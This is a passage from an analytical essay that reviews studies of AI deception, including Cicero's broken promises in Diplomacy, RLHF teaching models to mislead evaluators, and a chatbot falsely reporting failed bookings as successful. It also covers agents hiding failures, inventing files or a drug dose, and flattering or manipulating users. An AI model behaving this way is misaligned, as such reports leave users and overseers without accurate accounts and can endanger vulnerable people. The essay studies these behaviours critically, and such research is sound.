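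Gemini won every contest with honesty guidance, whereas Kimi won 90% with deception guidance. These results hardly support the claim in the paper's subtitle that "deception wins". But the honesty-guided agents weren't honest. Only about 40% of their messages contained falsehoods, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 under neutral reflection. Ying and colleagues attribute the higher number to the rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The study therefore has no honest strategy to compare with the deceptive ones.

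This also weakens the paper's finding that deception transfers better to new situations. Strategies developed in one scenario were tried in nine others. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won in all nine, and honesty-guided Qwen won in six, a difference of only three scenarios.

GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor that counted falsehoods, so the auditor might have missed the same false claims that convinced the client. This seems a smaller problem than the others, because the auditor could see the private profiles and the client couldn't. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions also chose the same winner as the client in 96% of them, and their counts of false claims correlated at 0.89 with the auditor's. But the experts used the same criteria as GPT-4o, so their agreement doesn't show that real clients would choose the same way.

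Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better. Testing this would require a few honest bidders in a population of deceptive ones, and enough rounds to see whether the honest ones spread. In the Bidding Arena, one agent revised its instructions once, while its rival and the client stayed as they were. The researchers chose a single revision to isolate its immediate effect, so the experiment can't show whether deception is stable. Clients who had paid for late websites might stop believing promises, as laptop buyers stop believing "good" when the misreport rate passes 0.75.

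### Games without any learning

In the sustainability game by Bhandary and colleagues, neither the models nor their prompts changed in response to results, so the agents' behavior came from pretraining and the prompt, not from learning during the game. The researchers compared about 18,700 of the agents' announcements about attacks with what the agents then did. The announcements did not match the actions in 44% of cases when the agents had no permission to lie, and in 65% when they had permission.

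Many of the mismatches may be honest changes of plan, but those should be about equally common in both conditions. The increase of 21 percentage points is therefore the clearer result, and it shows that one passage in the prompt can make false announcements much more frequent.

Bhandary and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false announcement:

- In a *bluff*, the agent threatens an attack and attacks nobody.
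- In a *diversion*, it names one target and attacks another.
- In a *backstab*, it promises peace and then attacks.

Permission doubled the share of diversions from 17% to 34%. Bluffs rose much less, from roughly 26% to 30%, calculated by subtracting the other kinds from the totals. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2% in all conditions, even though a promise of peace would seem the most useful thing to lie about. The agents broke such promises even less often when they could see a record of how truthful their neighbours had been, but the overall rate of false announcements stayed almost the same.

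The study doesn't show whether false announcements benefited the agents that made them. It measures survival and the state of the biosphere for the whole group, and both were higher when the prompt permitted lying. Without comparing agents that bluffed with agents that kept their word, we can't separate functional deception from error. It would also help to have each agent write down a private plan when it makes its public announcement, because a later change of mind could not explain a mismatch between the two.

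The players in Milkowski and Weninger's *Among Us* games did not learn either. They all ran on Llama 3.2, and the role in the impostors' prompt gave them a reason to mislead. Gemini, another language model, classified what the players said in meetings. Of the remarks it tried to sort by type of deception, 91.2% were equivocations (vague or noncommittal statements), 2.2% were falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed something. It could not classify the rest.

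Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises open falsehoods and leaves vagueness as the safer option. That is plausible, but they tested only one model and did not compare it with a version that lacked safety training. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that much of the vagueness could just be how Llama 3.2 talks when it has little information. Equivocation was the most common category for innocent crew members as well as for impostors, and the crew had no killings to hide.

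Equivocation was also more frequent in games where the players ejected more people, with a correlation of 0.57. The researchers interpret this as a response to suspicion. But each ejection requires a meeting, in which every surviving player speaks up to three times, so games with more ejections contain more remarks of every kind. The share of remarks that were vague would be a better measure than the number. None of the types of deception predicted which side won, so there is no sign that equivocation helped. Even if it had, there was no learning process that could have reinforced it.

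### Isolating the effect of reward

The laptop shop could run a cleaner test. Suppose it uses a language model as its selling agent, tells the model to describe every laptop truthfully, and makes four versions of the agent. The misreport rates below are invented.

| Version of the agent | Misreport rate q |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.02 |
| Trained on its own descriptions, picked at random | 0.03 |
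| Trained on the descriptions that buyers preferred | 0.10 |
| Trained on the descriptions preferred by buyers who also saw the test result | 0.03 |

The untrained version shows what pretraining and the prompt produce. Training on random picks adds 0.01, which is the effect of fine-tuning itself. The buyers' preferences add another 0.07, which disappears when buyers know each laptop's condition. From this, the shop could conclude that the extra false descriptions spread because they misinformed buyers. If q were still 0.10 when buyers knew the condition, the cause would have to be something else they liked, such as an enthusiastic style that happens to produce false claims.

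El and Zou's experiments include equivalents of the first and third versions. A similar control for the Bidding Arena would let agents rewrite their instructions after feedback from a contest between other agents.

Lewis and colleagues came closer to a full answer in 2017. They had four agents negotiate with the same frozen partner. All four had learned to imitate people, but one was also trained on reward, one also planned, and one did both. Counting how often each agent demanded a worthless item and later conceded it would have shown how much training and planning each contributed to this behavior. The same count in the 5,808 human dialogues would have shown how much of the behavior the agents could have copied from people.

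## Whether the agents intend to mislead, and how to tell

Even after comparing these four versions, the shop wouldn't know whether its agent writes false descriptions in order to misinform anyone. Researchers disagree about whether that matters, and some think it is too early to ask this about a language model.

### Three views of intent

Most philosophers treat intent as part of what "deception" means. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) adopts a definition by the philosopher Thomas Carson, under which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you don't hold yourself. Two of the paper's examples don't count as deception because the false belief is caused unintentionally. In one, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise distorts the message and misleads the submarine that receives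 it. In the other, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time mistakenly calls a ball in when it was out.

The best argument for this view is that intent helps predict what someone will do next. An umpire with a poor view of one line may make exactly the same mistakes as one who was bribed to favour a player. But if both get a better view, the honest umpire will correct the call and the bribed one will look for another excuse.

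Others think the functional description is enough. Park and colleagues defend this view in a 2023 survey that shares the title *AI Deception* with the 2025 survey discussed earlier. They count behavior as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting something other than the truth. One of their examples comes from a text game in which language-model agents secretly kill other players. The killers often made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." Such a remark isn't false and its wording reveals no motive, but it made the other players less likely to identify the killer. Researchers can measure such effects without agreeing on what a belief is.

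On a third view, it is too early to say that language models have beliefs or intentions. Park and colleagues describe two versions of this view and reject both. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue that a language model plays a role set by the prompt, such as a professor or a sports fan, so a lie may belong to the character and reveal nothing about what the model believes. Bender and colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots" that predict the next word without understanding it, because their training never connected words to the physical world.

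Park and colleagues reply that a model can also learn deceptive roles, sometimes unexpectedly. They lean towards functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief if it plays the role of a belief in producing behavior, whatever the system is made of. But they acknowledge that other philosophers require more, such as inner representations that have meaning and cause the behavior.

The parrot argument seems weaker for a selling agent than for a model that only continues text, because the agent's words depend on test results and bring in sales. The role argument is harder to dismiss. It is perhaps most useful as a demand for evidence of intention, since assuming an intention helps only if it predicts something that a simpler explanation doesn't.

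### Belief and intention as behavior

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by what an agent does, which makes such predictions possible. An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. In this sense, the buyer of a bad laptop believes the laptop is good, because the buyer pays for it and would have refused it had they known it was bad.

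An agent *intends* an effect if that effect was its reason for acting. To test this, we can ask whether the agent would have acted differently if the effect was going to happen anyway. If so, the effect was its reason.

Their main example is a game between an army and its rival. The army is strong with probability 0.9, and only the army knows whether it is. It either defends its position or retreats, and then the rival decides whether to attack. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 points to the army. It gets 1 more point for doing what suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. The rival wants to attack only a weak army. In the equilibrium they study, the army always defends, and the rival attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army has these payoffs:

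| Weak army's choice | Rival attacks only after a retreat | Rival never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

A weak army defends because it scores 2 by defending and only 1 by retreating. It would do better to retreat if its rival were never going to attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack.

Under the definition that Ward and colleagues build from these parts, a sender deceives a receiver about a statement if:

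- the sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision;
- the receiver believes the statement, and it is false;
- the sender does not believe it.

A weak army that defends meets all three conditions. The umpire and a selling agent with a faulty testing device don't meet the third.

The first condition concerns what the receiver does, not what the receiver believes, so an agent that only wants the sale can meet the definition without caring what the buyer believes. The technical sense of "belief" also has the odd consequence that even a strong army doesn't believe it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak, and its behavior therefore doesn't depend on its strength. Likewise, a selling agent that reads every test result and calls every laptop good doesn't believe, by this definition, that a good laptop is good.

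### A buyer who will buy anyway

The shop can use the definition of intention to test the agent, by giving it a buyer who has already paid, cannot return the laptop and will take it however the agent describes it. An agent that calls bad laptops good in order to create a false belief, and so make a sale, has no reason to do so with this buyer, whereas one that does it out of fixed habit will continue.

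Having no reason to continue is not yet a reason to stop, since either description now earns the same commission. The weak army had a reason to change its behavior, because retreating was worth an extra point. The shop can provide one by paying the agent a bonus of 0.1 for each accurate description and including this bonus in its training. The agent then earns the following for a bad laptop:

| Description | Ordinary buyer | Buyer who has already paid |
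|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 1 | 1 |
| "Bad" | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose the agent's misreport rate is still 0.25 after this training. The shop stops training and has the agent describe 400 bad laptops to each kind of buyer. The agent should tell ordinary buyers that about 100 of them are good. If it also tells buyers who have paid that about 100 are good, the misreports are a habit. If it tells them that almost none are good, it was probably misreporting to make sales. The shop has to stop training first because the reward with buyers who have paid is 1.1 − 0.04q per laptop, so continued training would gradually remove even a habit.

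Neither result is conclusive. An agent that carries on may have missed or misunderstood the information that the buyer had paid. If the test result is its only input, it can't receive that information. An agent that stops may have met buyers who had already paid in training and learned a separate habit for them. The shop should therefore use situations that are new to the agent, and vary why the sale is certain.

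The test also can't distinguish an agent that tries to influence the buyer's beliefs from one that has only learned that the word "good" leads to sales. It can help to add a buyer who has read the test result and wants only good laptops. The first agent should see that a false description won't work on this buyer, while the second would still try it. But Ward and colleagues warn that behavior may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

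The definition is also ambiguous. Ward and colleagues assume that agents choose policies that maximise their reward, but for a trained agent, this "choice" could mean either the training or what the finished agent does. The difference matters for the evolved robots with 30 connections. A robot with the simple rule of shining away from the food would keep doing so among robots that ignore blue light, because the rule doesn't depend on how other robots respond, so by this test it doesn't intend to mislead.

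But if the robots had evolved among companions that ignored the light, selection would not have favoured the rule. If evolution counts as the choice, then the robots intended to mislead, and so does nearly every agent whose misleading signals persist because of their effect. It makes more sense to test the finished agent, because rerunning its training can show what its signals are for but not whether the agent can adjust them to that purpose.

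### Cicero's promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at once, and no promise is binding. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 online games. Cicero scored more than twice the average of its 82 opponents, who weren't told they were playing against an AI.

Cicero combines a language model with a planner. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains that the planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to. The language model then writes messages that fit those moves. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with Cicero's plan before any filtering, compared with 76% when the model was given neither the plan nor the board.

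But the planner recalculates after every message that Cicero sends or receives, and Cicero plays whatever plan it has at the end of the turn. It can promise support that it currently plans to give, then drop the plan a few minutes later. Its final move is the action a with the highest value of

$$u(a) + 0.003 \log \tau(a)$$

where u(a) is the expected value of the action and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose it after the same conversation. Suppose people who had made a certain promise would keep it 90% of the time and make one particular treacherous move 1% of the time. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.0135. Cicero would betray its partner if that raised its expected value by any more than this.

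Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, wrote that it was designed to "never intentionally backstab" because its messages match its current plans. Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and concluded the opposite. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before it made its offer to England.

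The order of the messages suggests a plan to deceive, but a transcript doesn't record what the planner had chosen when Cicero sent each message. The plan could have changed from attack to defence and back again, which would be a different fault from making England a promise with no plan to keep it. A saved copy of the plan for each message would show which happened.

Cicero may not have been honest even if every message matched its current plan. Bakhtin and colleagues used the planner only for the current turn. For later turns, the moves behind a message came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year didn't express any plan of Cicero's. Meta also says that the filters used to select Cicero's messages were partly meant to maximise value. One filter rejected messages that would reduce the value of Cicero's intended move, for instance by revealing an attack to its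 victim. This favours deception by omission, since Cicero could send true messages while withholding the one the victim most needed.

The planner also had no control over what Cicero said about anything other than moves. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues attribute this to a goal of building trust. Imitation seems a simpler explanation, because the model learned from millions of messages written by people, who presumably make such excuses.

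*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later reported on 24 games in which people knew that some of the players were Cicero. Software compared the moves that players promised with the moves they made. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. The lower rate may not mean that Cicero was more honest, because it wrote about twice as many messages. Counting all recipients, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per player per game and people about 1.4. In a separate check, only 51% of the messages that the software flagged contained a broken commitment.

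We can't tell from these numbers whether Cicero intended to deceive. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the player didn't intend to deceive, because it affects the other player's beliefs and decisions. We also can't rely on the players' suspicions. Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Of the 162 human messages they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies.

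Applying the test with the paid-up buyer to Cicero would require a game in which England was certain to leave the North Sea undefended. Cicero would probably make its promise anyway, because its filters reject harmful messages but don't require messages to be useful. Still, it comes closer to intending its effects than the robots do, because its planner predicts how other players will respond and, before the language model writes a message, looks for a move by the recipient that would benefit Cicero.

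### Written reasons as evidence

Language-model agents can also write down their reasons. Ying and colleagues studied the reasons three models wrote in the Bidding Arena under a prompt that allowed misrepresentation. With neutral guidance, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the false claims were deliberate rather than hallucinated.

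The agents also assessed whether they had been deceptive. With neutral guidance or guidance to be honest, they identified every case that the auditor had flagged. With guidance to deceive, Gemini identified only 67% and Qwen 70%, although neither labelled an honest statement deceptive. Ying and colleagues interpret the missed cases as a form of self-deception.

However, an agent can recognise a false claim afterwards by comparing it with its private profile. The auditor, which had no part in writing the bids, did the same. Self-assessment therefore shows that a model can find the contradiction, but not why it made the claim. The missed cases aren't necessarily self-deception either. The guidance had put winning above ethics, which may have changed what the models were willing to call deception.

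When the agents admitted deception, they also justified it. Gemini called it a necessary strategic move, Qwen said it was following instructions to win, and Kimi called it ordinary bluffing. Ying and colleagues treat all three as rationalisations, but Qwen's explanation is close to the truth, because the prompt permitted misrepresentation as a way to win. Human negotiators often make Kimi's excuse, so the model could have learned it from human text. Gemini wrote about hiding its budget from a seller, which fits poorly with a game in which the bidders offer services to a client.

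A model can also give a convincing but wrong explanation of what caused its answer. Park and colleagues describe a model that had to predict who had committed a crime. It gave an elaborate justification for its choice, but measurements showed that the suspects' race had determined the answer. Training can make such explanations harder to interpret. El and Zou's 2025 experiments reinforced the reasoning that accompanied popular texts, whether or not that reasoning accurately described how the model had produced them.

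Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it can influence the action. Park and colleagues describe how GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. GPT-4 reasoned that it should deceive the person, then claimed to have a vision disability. This sequence doesn't prove that GPT-4 would have told the truth if its reasoning had been different.

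The shop could test this by having its agent write a private note before each description. Suppose one note reads, "The battery is dead and the buyer will leave if I mention it." The shop replaces it with a note saying that the buyer has already paid, then lets the agent write the description. If the agent now mentions the battery, the note helps determine what it writes. If the description stays the same over many trials, the notes probably have little to do with the agent's reasons. Rewarding the agent for innocent notes would spoil the test, because the agent could learn to write an innocent note followed by a false description.

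### What intent predicts

Whether the agent intends to mislead would matter most once the shop tries to stop the false descriptions. Suppose a filter stops the agent from calling any laptop "good" if it failed its test. If the agent only has a habit of using that word and its training has ended, the filter solves the problem. If training continues, the agent may find another profitable false description by chance, but this can be slow, as the first rise in its misreport rate was.

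An agent that intends to mislead a buyer can do so without such an accident. It can avoid mentioning the battery, praise the new screen or suggest that a customer returned the laptop unused. It can also adapt to the buyer, for example by not mentioning the battery to someone who knows how to test one and lying about it to someone who doesn't. It would have a reason to describe laptops honestly whenever it expected an inspection, which would make occasional checks less informative.

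An agent may replace a blocked false signal with another without intending to mislead. A language model that can't write "good" may write "in great condition" because the phrases are similar, or because it has a general habit of writing enthusiastically. A better sign of intent would be a new method that works only because a particular buyer doesn't know something, especially if the agent stops using it once the buyer finds out. The experiments with robots, negotiators and bidders didn't test for this, since none of them blocked a successful false signal in a finished agent to see what replaced it.

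## How the false information reaches people

In most experiments so far, the receivers were other programs, and nobody outside the laboratory acted on a false message. False information can reach people in at least three ways. People may rate an agent's answers during training, so the agent learns to give answers that win their approval. An agent may carry out a task and then give its user a false report of how it went. A claim may also pass through several agents before a person reads a summary of it.

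### When approval is the reward

A common way to train chatbots is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a chatbot's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. When a rater misses a mistake, the chatbot is rewarded for it, just as a selling agent earns its commission when a buyer trusts its false "good".

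In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how much approval and correctness can differ, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage has three minutes to decide which answer is right. In the second, a model writes a program, and an evaluator has ten minutes to decide whether it is correct and can run tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew the programming language. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

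For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments by people who evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of its tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had similarly relied mostly on a few simple tests of their own.

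| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions. We can work out roughly where the extra approval went. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Approval A and the evaluators' error rate E are then

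$$A = ct + (1-c)f \qquad\qquad E = c(1-t) + (1-c)f$$

If c stays the same, approving more wrong outputs raises A and E equally, while approving more correct outputs raises A and lowers E. For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. In the first row of the table, errors rose by much more than approval, which means that evaluators also became less willing to approve correct answers. They ended up wrong more often than someone tossing a coin. (The comparison with a coin is slightly unfair, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection.)

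The evaluators spent slightly longer on a program from the trained model (558 seconds) than on one from the untrained model (540 seconds), so they hadn't become lazy. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and no longer argued for one answer and then the other. Its programs were harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators thought of. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests in the original dataset. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

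Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for true correctness, which corresponds to the version of the selling agent whose buyers could see the test result. They evaluated these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs grew much less than under the earlier reward. This comparison is the best reason to call the convincing wrong answers functional deception, because they spread much less when the judges couldn't be fooled.

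It doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. The selling agent has a test result for every laptop, but a model that doesn't know the answer to a question still has to pick one and defend it. If it can't learn to answer more accurately, it can win more approval only by defending its answers more persuasively, whether they are right or wrong.

The evaluators in that study earned more for correct judgments, but ordinary users can click "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" for any reason. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on such clicks from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tries to book something like a flight, but its booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot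 mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead acted as if it had never tried to book, or asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

This is close to the selling agent's situation, except that the reward is approval instead of commission. Before this training, the chatbot had almost never misbehaved.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, as they might tell a therapist. Only some, the vulnerable users, rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is better evidence of targeted manipulation than of targeted deception, since encouragement needn't contain or imply anything false. The vulnerable users were also easy to recognise.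 The researchers had another model write a background for each user, and the vulnerable users' backgrounds included hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

Targeting would still be a problem for anyone who monitors averages. Suppose the selling agent calls every bad laptop good to the most trusting 2% of buyers, but never does so with the rest. Its overall misreport rate is then 0.02, the same as for the version without further training in the shop's test. But q is 1 for the trusting buyers, so they learn nothing when the agent calls a laptop good.

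Both studies used models far smaller than today's commercial ones, but in spring 2025 a similar reward caused trouble in ChatGPT, a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

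OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which was part of what the model had learned to win.

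This explanation fits the two experiments, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. It gave no results for a version trained without the clicks and no figures for how often the flattery misled anyone. Telling a user that a hopeless business plan is excellent would be functional deception if such praise had earned approval in training, but agreeing that someone has had a bad day would not be. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even if only some of them used the updated model, a rare false reassurance could have reached many people within a few days.

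### When an agent reports on its own work

The booking chatbot learned to hide failures under a reward that the researchers had chosen and could inspect. With commercial agents, outsiders usually see only the finished behavior. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven language models 200 tasks that they could not complete as requested, in fields such as medicine, economics and law. A tool was broken or missing, for example, or a file did not contain the answer. The instructions never asked for deception. The researchers count a report as deceptive if

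$$\Phi(R, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

where g is the goal, R the agent's final report, τ the record of what it actually did, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In other words, the report describes a success and the record shows a failure. If the agent disclosed that it had guessed or simulated something, they counted it as honest.

| Problem | What the agent did without telling the user | Average of the 11 models | Range |
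|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Answered anyway | 63% | 28–98% |
| File lacks the answer | Answered anyway | 76% | 55–90% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Used the other file | 54% | 3–90% |
| No download tool | Hid the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
| No download tool | Saved an invented file | 22% | 5–43% |
| Requested file doesn't exist | Hid the failure | 58% | 0–83% |
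| Requested file doesn't exist | Saved an invented file | 45% | 0–70% |

The models differed a lot, and none reported accurately throughout. GPT-5 reported every failure when the requested file didn't exist, but did not report 72.5% of them when it merely lacked a download tool. Llama-3.1-405B almost never substituted a similar file, but it left nearly all its failed downloads unreported. GPT-5 also judged all the reports, including its own, which is a reason for some extra caution about its scores.

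In one task, an agent searched for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and found none, according to its log. It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Unlike in the case of the faulty laptop tester, the agent had information that contradicted its report.

Nobody rewarded the agents during the study, so whether this was functional deception depends on their earlier training. Guo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models have learned to give answers that look helpful and complete, and that they treat error messages as minor because they aren't penalised for ignoring them. If raters during training preferred a report that looked finished to an admission of failure, as the users of the booking chatbot did, the hidden failures are functional deception.

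Some of the cases may be errors. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which leaves little room for reporting a problem. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models, the share of hidden failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. An agent may also misread a file and wrongly conclude that it contains the answer. But neither explains well why an agent would invent a document and save it under the name of the one the user had requested. The agents could also often recognise a failure. When told not to guess and to report anything unusual, the same three models hid failures in 25–50% of cases, compared with 64–83% without those instructions.

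The laptop shop could have this problem even if it paid no commission. Suppose the agent has to test 100 laptops, 40 of which are bad, and the testing device breaks after 50. The agent describes the other 50 as good and reports that it tested all 100. About 20 of the untested laptops are bad, so q is 0.5, and only three in four of the laptops described as good really are. If the shop had trained the agent by rewarding reports of completed tests, these false reports would be functional deception, with the shop's owner as the receiver. They would be errors if the agent wrote "good" simply because most laptops are.

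Agents with more freedom than those in Guo's benchmark also report work they haven't done. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents with their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the computer contradicted the report.

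One of the agents, Ash, agreed to keep a researcher's secret, and she then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its email account, and she agreed. Ash announced that the reset was complete, but it had actually disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. The researchers describe agents that reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible.

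Ash's announcement looks more like an error than functional deception. Ash lost access to its email and gained nothing obvious, and an agent that confuses its own email program with the stored messages could make this mistake in good faith. Shapira and colleagues make no claim about what the agents intended. Their study shows that false reports of this kind happen outside benchmarks, but we don't know how common they are, because they didn't try to estimate this and their set-up ignored some of the software's security recommendations.

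### When a claim passes through several agents

Suppose the selling agent honestly writes, "The battery seems fine, but I couldn't test it." A second agent collects offers from several shops, a third compares them, and a fourth recommends one to the buyer. If one of them shortens the sentence to "battery fine", the agents after it receive only the shorter version, so they can't restore the doubt or tell whether the claim came from a test or from the seller.

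*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) measured this kind of loss with a version of the game of telephone. The researchers gave a language model a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, passed the model's message to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 100 steps. They ran the whole chain 100 times. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Quotations and percentages typically disappeared within one to three steps. Hedges, such as a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", typically disappeared after about one step.

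Chains of 100 agents are presumably rare, but a hedge that is lost after one step is lost in short chains too. However, each copy of the model had instructions to share "the important parts" of the message, so some of the loss is due to those instructions. Instructions to preserve sources and doubts might have produced a different result.

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The chain made tentative claims firmer and toned down exaggerated ones, so a reader at the end can no longer tell a guess from an established fact by its tone.

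In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports, to find out what happens to false claims. The first agent extracts figures from company filings, and the researchers altered its output before it reached the second. The second agent calculates changes and ratios, the third turns them into prose, and the fourth reviews the text without seeing the filings. In their example, a false figure for Boeing's costs becomes a false growth rate, then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds", which the fourth agent approves.

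At each stage, GPT-4o checked the text for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures. It caught 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output, 60.4% after the calculations, 53.2% in the prose and 50.9% after the review. A program that compared the text with the original data caught 91.9% at the start and 67.1% at the end. In the final reports, 23.7% of the errors were caught by neither method.

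That last number may overstate how many errors reached the reader unnoticed, because an error that an agent dropped from the text would also have gone uncaught. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with a different model, 60.7% of the planted figures were still in the final report. Some of the others may have affected growth rates calculated from them, which are harder to trace.

Unsupported claims don't always increase as an answer passes from agent to agent. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains on general topics and scored each answer for claims that reference facts did not support. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed unsupported claims without making the answers more accurate overall.

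These chains may have done better for two reasons. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, whereas the financial agents received only the previous agent's text. A language model may also know enough about a general topic to correct a mistake, but it can hardly work out a company's costs or the details of the laptop's battery without a source that gives them.

When agents share a message board or read each other's summaries, the same claim can also reach an agent several times. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents may then mistake repetition for independent support. The laptop example shows how much this can matter. Before reading anything, the odds that a laptop is good are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. With q at 0.25, the description "good" is four times as likely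 for a good laptop as for a bad one, so it raises the odds to 6, which is the familiar probability of 0.857. Suppose the buyer's assistant finds three web pages that call the laptop good, all copied from the same description. If it treats them as three independent tests, it calculates

$$1.5 \times 4^3 = 96$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. The correct answer is still 0.857, since the copies add no evidence.

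*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) found that repetition affected whether agents scheduling a meeting accepted false information. Hostile agents had falsely claimed on a shared message board that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which other agents had accepted this and asked those agents again after removing repeated false claims. Correct answers rose from 18% to 80%. Removing the same number of messages at random left 41% of the answers false, so part of the improvement may have come from having fewer messages on the board. Removing only the message that seemed most necessary for the false answer left 50% false, mainly because other messages supported the same claim.

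Repeating a falsehood isn't always enough to spread it. In the experiments in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a plainly stated falsehood had almost no effect in most settings, while one worded to suit the sending agent's role spread far more. The paper's mathematical model predicts that a falsehood will initially grow if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

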